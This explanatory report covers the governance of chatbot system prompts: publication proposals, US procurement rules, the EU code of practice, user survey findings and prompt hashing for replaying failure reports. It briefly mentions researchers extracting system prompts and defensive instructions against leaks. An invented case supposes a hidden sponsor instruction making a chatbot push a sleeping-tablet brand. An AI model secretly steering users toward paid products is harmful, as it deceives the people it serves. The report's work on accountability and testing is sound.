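In July 2025, Willison made the narrower proposal that xAI's repository update automatically whenever the company deployed a new prompt. If the same program deployed and published each prompt, an employee who skipped the review would still leave a public record, and a tester could match the time of a screenshot to the version then in use. But this would not capture text that other software adds later, as happened with Grok that month. To include it, xAI would have to publish the assembled text, with users' personal details removed.

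The Future of Life Institute uses a transparency indicator to compare what companies disclose. In the November 2025 edition, it found no transparency about frontier models' system prompts at six of eight companies: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Anyone can download the weights of Meta's Llama models and DeepSeek's R1, but a tester who holds those weights fixed may still not know what instructions the companies' own apps add.

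Anthropic and xAI were the two exceptions. For Anthropic, the institute listed three updates each for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and one each for Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. A tester can tell from these counts that a report naming only "Opus 4" may concern any of several prompts, but would need the dated texts to find the right one. The institute's summary is also unreliable on dates, since it places Grok's February 2025 edit in 2024.

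### What users want to see

For *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann and colleagues collected 1,309 system prompts, 1,107 of them for custom chatbots built for a single purpose, and sorted the contents into seven topics. They then showed 109 people examples from these topics and asked what they wanted to know and control.

About 68% of participants definitely wanted some transparency about system prompts, and another 21% wanted it in certain situations, such as when a chatbot gives legal or medical advice. The sampling error on the combined 89% is about six percentage points either way. The participants may also differ from chatbot users in general, which is a bigger uncertainty. Only 12% had been unaware that system prompts exist, and 44% used AI at least daily. The researchers had also just explained system prompts to them, which may have increased their interest.

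Among respondents to a question about timing, 60% wanted the information when they first used a chatbot and 55% wanted it when the system changed. If users were notified of each change, they would know that a screenshot from the previous day might come from a different configuration. The full prompt was the most popular format (27%), followed by a summary (23%). A tester could learn of an edit from a summary but couldn't use it to replay a conversation.

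When participants chose which topics to see, only 7.6% of their choices were for deployment and operation, which includes the date and the available tools. An operator that published only what most users find interesting could therefore leave out the text needed to replay a failed search or calendar request.

Most participants (79%) also wanted some influence over the prompt, although only 8% wanted unrestricted editing. Giving users more control would create more versions of the prompt, so a failure report would also have to record the user's choices.

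### US procurement guidance

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which limits federal agencies to buying language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Vendors can disclose a system prompt as evidence of neutrality, but can also use other documents. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for agencies, followed with detailed guidance in December. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, lists what agencies must request from every vendor of a language model:

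- an acceptable use policy;
- model, system or data cards, which summarise training, risks and test results;
- resources that help people use the model properly;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

System prompts are not on this list. They appear under "enhanced" transparency, which an agency may ask for if its planned use requires more information. The agency can then request the instructions that guide the model's answers, especially where information is incomplete or contradictory, and can ask a reseller to disclose any system prompt it has added. Vought notes that agencies may decide they need additional documentation for public-facing chatbots.

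The vendor gives this information to the agency. The memo does not require anyone to publish it, so a member of the public who gets a bad answer from an agency's chatbot gains no right to see the prompt. The memo also does not require a log of prompt edits. A footnote recommends only that agencies consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new features or components, and a changed sentence in a prompt may not count as either.

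An agency can still turn an optional request into a contractual duty. Under the memo, agencies should make the relevant requirements material to payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The contract could also require a dated copy of every prompt, although that suggestion is not in the memo. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo in Lawfare for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies need to amend existing contracts only where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

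### The EU code of practice

The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers models with "systemic risk", including any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A company that signs the code must include the system prompt in a Model Report before it puts such a model on the market (Measure 7.1, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025).

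The report goes to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The company's model evaluation teams should also receive the system prompt. Publication is optional, and the public may get only a summary of the report.

The code is voluntary. Companies can comply with the EU's AI Act by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The rules underlying the code took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to start a year later.

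The wording "the system prompt" is awkward because one model can run under several. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that companies must submit the prompts for all their own products that use the model. His example is Grok 4, whose chat prompt included an instruction about political neutrality that the prompt for outside developers lacked. Officials who received only one of these prompts would have incomplete information. He thinks companies probably don't have to submit prompts written by outside developers. Chan works at GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI governance, and his reading is not an official interpretation.

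The code does require a changelog in each updated Model Report, explaining what changed and why, with a version number and date. A company must update the report if something has materially undermined its case that the model's risks are acceptable. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. After an update, it has five business days to give the AI Office the new version.

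Suppose a company that has signed the code edits its chat prompt on Monday and reverses the edit on Wednesday. If the edit did not materially affect the safety case, the company would not have to update its report, and the AI Office might never receive Monday's text. Chan, however, argues that submitted prompts must match those in use, because the code defines a system prompt as text that the model receives before a user interaction begins. He does not say how quickly a company would have to submit each routine edit.

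In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann and colleagues examined the memo, the code and other policy documents. They found that such policies tend to assume people can infer an operator's intentions from a prompt and predict a model's behaviour from it. Neither assumption was reliable in the research they reviewed, so officials who only read prompts may get a "false sense of control". This is less of a problem for replays, because a tester can run the model with the prompt and count the failures.

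Australia's Digital Transformation Agency made a clearer commitment to recording changes in a government trial. It planned change controls for the models, prompts and data used in evaluating procurement applications, so that the results could be replicated. An agency can arrange this more easily for its own trial than for a chatbot it buys from someone else.

| Proposal or rule | Who receives the prompt | Record of changes | Use to an outsider with a failure report |
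|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's proposal | The public, with some redactions | Not specified | Can test the published text and look for suspicious lines |
| Willison's proposal for xAI | The public | Every deployed version | Can replay with the right version, if no other software added text |
| US procurement memo | A federal agency, if it asks | No log required | None, unless the agency shares the text |
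| EU code of practice | The AI Office and evaluation teams | Changelog for the Model Report | None directly, though officials could investigate |

### Objections to publication

Neumann and colleagues report that 73% of participants in the user survey considered security a valid objection to publishing system prompts, and 57% thought the same of misuse. Someone who can read the exact wording of a safety rule can look for requests that it does not cover. However, attackers can often get the text anyway. Researchers have repeatedly extracted system prompts with high success rates across many models, although some defensive instructions reduce leaks. Secrecy may hinder testers more than attackers, because an approximate copy is often enough for an attacker, while a tester investigating one sentence needs an exact copy.

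A few passages may be too dangerous to publish. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a list of secret bomb-making techniques that a model must not mention. The project would let companies redact such a passage if they explained why and gave people reason to trust the redaction, for instance by having outside experts check it. A replay would then lack part of the prompt, but that would probably matter little for a complaint about flattery.

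Trade secrets are a more serious concern for tool instructions than for general rules about tone. Mehta's experiment with Google's design prompt suggests that such instructions can have commercial value. A company could deposit them with a regulator or auditor instead of publishing them, but outsiders would then have to ask that body to run the replay. xAI released its prompts under a licence that allows reuse, so at least one company judged the commercial risk acceptable for the text it published.

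An operator may also run many variants of a system prompt at once. A template with ten on-off settings produces 1,024 possible prompts, so publishing every combination would be pointless. The operator could publish the template and its settings, then show users which settings applied to each answer. It would have to do the same for experiments that give different users different instructions.

The hardest objection to answer is that the published text may not be what the chatbot receives. The AI Futures Project replies that regulators, investors and journalists already punish companies for lying about their products. It also wants legal protection for employees who reveal a secret prompt. This is a reasonable answer to deliberate deception, but a company can still publish the wrong file by mistake. Chan suggests that officials compare submitted prompts with leaked ones and ask how companies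 prevent unauthorised edits. Neither check would let a user identify which prompt produced a particular answer.

### How a prompt identifier would work

A prompt identifier is a label the operator would attach to each answer to show which system prompt the model received. The simplest kind is a version number, but someone could edit the prompt and forget to change the number.

A cryptographic hash, a code that a program calculates from a text, avoids this problem. Even a tiny change to the text produces a different code. With the common method SHA-256, the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A SHA-256 code always has 64 characters, even for a prompt of 20,000 words. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code or to reconstruct a long, unknown prompt from its code.

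An operator could use hashes as follows:

1. The software fills in the template and assembles the text for the model.
2. It calculates one hash for the template and another for the assembled text.
3. It attaches both to the answer, along with the time and the name of the snapshot, and includes them when the user shares the conversation.
4. The operator publishes each template in a dated log. Anyone can calculate the hash of a published file and compare it with the one on the answer.

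The template and the assembled text need separate hashes because the assembled text may contain the date, which would change its hash every day. The template's hash would change only when someone edited the template. The assembled text may also contain personal details, such as the user's city. A stranger with the template could guess the city, calculate the hash for each guess and see which one matched. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random value to the text before hashing it and giving that value only to the user.

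Hashes would be useful even if the prompts stayed secret. If the original answer and a series of replays without the failure had the same template hash, the tester could rule out a template edit as the explanation. The failure could still be rare, the screenshot could be fabricated, or another part of the system could have changed.

A hash could also confirm a leaked template if the leak was exact. A single missing space would change the hash, so a mismatch would not show that the leak was badly wrong.

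The log itself needs protection against later alteration. One method is to include the previous entry's hash when calculating each new one:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, dateₙ, promptₙ)

Here H is the hash function and hₙ is the code for entry n. If the operator altered an old prompt or its date, that entry's code and all later ones would change, so anyone who had saved a recent code would notice. The method can't show that the operator entered the correct date, but outsiders who saved the latest code every day could narrow down when each entry appeared.

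### What a hash would not prove

The operator calculates the prompt's hash, so users still have to trust the operator's software. That software could hash the approved prompt and send the model a different one, either deliberately or because another program added a paragraph after the hashing step. The operator should therefore calculate the hash just before the text reaches the model. An independent auditor could inspect the running software to check this.

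A digital signature would let readers detect whether someone had altered an answer before posting it. The operator would use a secret key to sign the user's message, the answer, the time and the hashes as one record, and anyone could check the signature with the matching public key. But a valid signature would show only that the operator issued the record, and the hashes in it could still be wrong.

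Two answers with the same prompt hash could still come from different model weights, search results or filters. OpenAI's system fingerprint covers more of the configuration, but the company is phasing it out. A different prompt hash also doesn't prove that the prompt change caused a difference in the answers, since the operator might have replaced the model on the same day.

### A worked failure report

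*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for standardised flaw reports that would make failures easier to submit and reproduce. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* has a reporting format for serious incidents. Under Measure 9.2, companies must report the dates, the harm, the model involved and the chain of events. They must also analyse the root cause, including the inputs that contributed to the output, which could be read to include the system prompt. A company can look up those inputs in its own records, but a user usually can't.

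In this invented report, a user asked a chatbot called Larkspur how to sleep on an overnight flight, and it recommended a brand of sleeping tablet called Dormivel. The user suspects a hidden advertising instruction.

| Field | Entry | Can a user fill it in today? |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 October 2026, 14:10 UTC | Yes |
| Product | Larkspur app for Android, version 4.2 | Yes |
| Account type and settings | Free account, memory off, location set to Leeds | Mostly, but the operator may be running hidden experiments |
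| Model name | "Larkspur 3", as displayed in the app | Yes for the displayed name, usually not for the snapshot |
| Full conversation | Shared link with the user's only message and the complete answer | Yes for the visible text, not for hidden additions |
| Prompt version | Unknown | No, although the user can note the latest published prompt if there is one |
| Tools | Web search on, no search shown | Partly, because the app may not show every tool call |
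| Definition of failure | The answer recommends a brand of medicine that the user did not mention | Yes |
| Replays on 5 October | 20 new conversations between 14:30 and 15:10 | Yes |
| Failures on 5 October | 6 | Yes |
| Replays on 6 October | 20 new conversations with the same account and settings | Yes |
| Failures on 6 October | 0 | Yes |

The user correctly left the original answer out of the count, because it prompted the test and including it would exaggerate the failure rate. Six failures in 20 replays is a rate of 30%, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 52%. If the rate had been the same on both days, there would have been only about a 2% chance of all six failures falling on one day. Assuming the replays were independent, the report is fairly good evidence that something changed overnight.

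Because the prompt field is empty, nobody outside the company can tell whether the change was in the prompt. If Larkspur had attached hashes and the template's hash differed between the two days, a prompt edit would be the first explanation to test. A tester would then need both versions of the template and access to the snapshot that answered on 5 October. If that snapshot recommended Dormivel with the first prompt and stopped when the tester removed one line about sponsors, the user's suspicion would be well supported.
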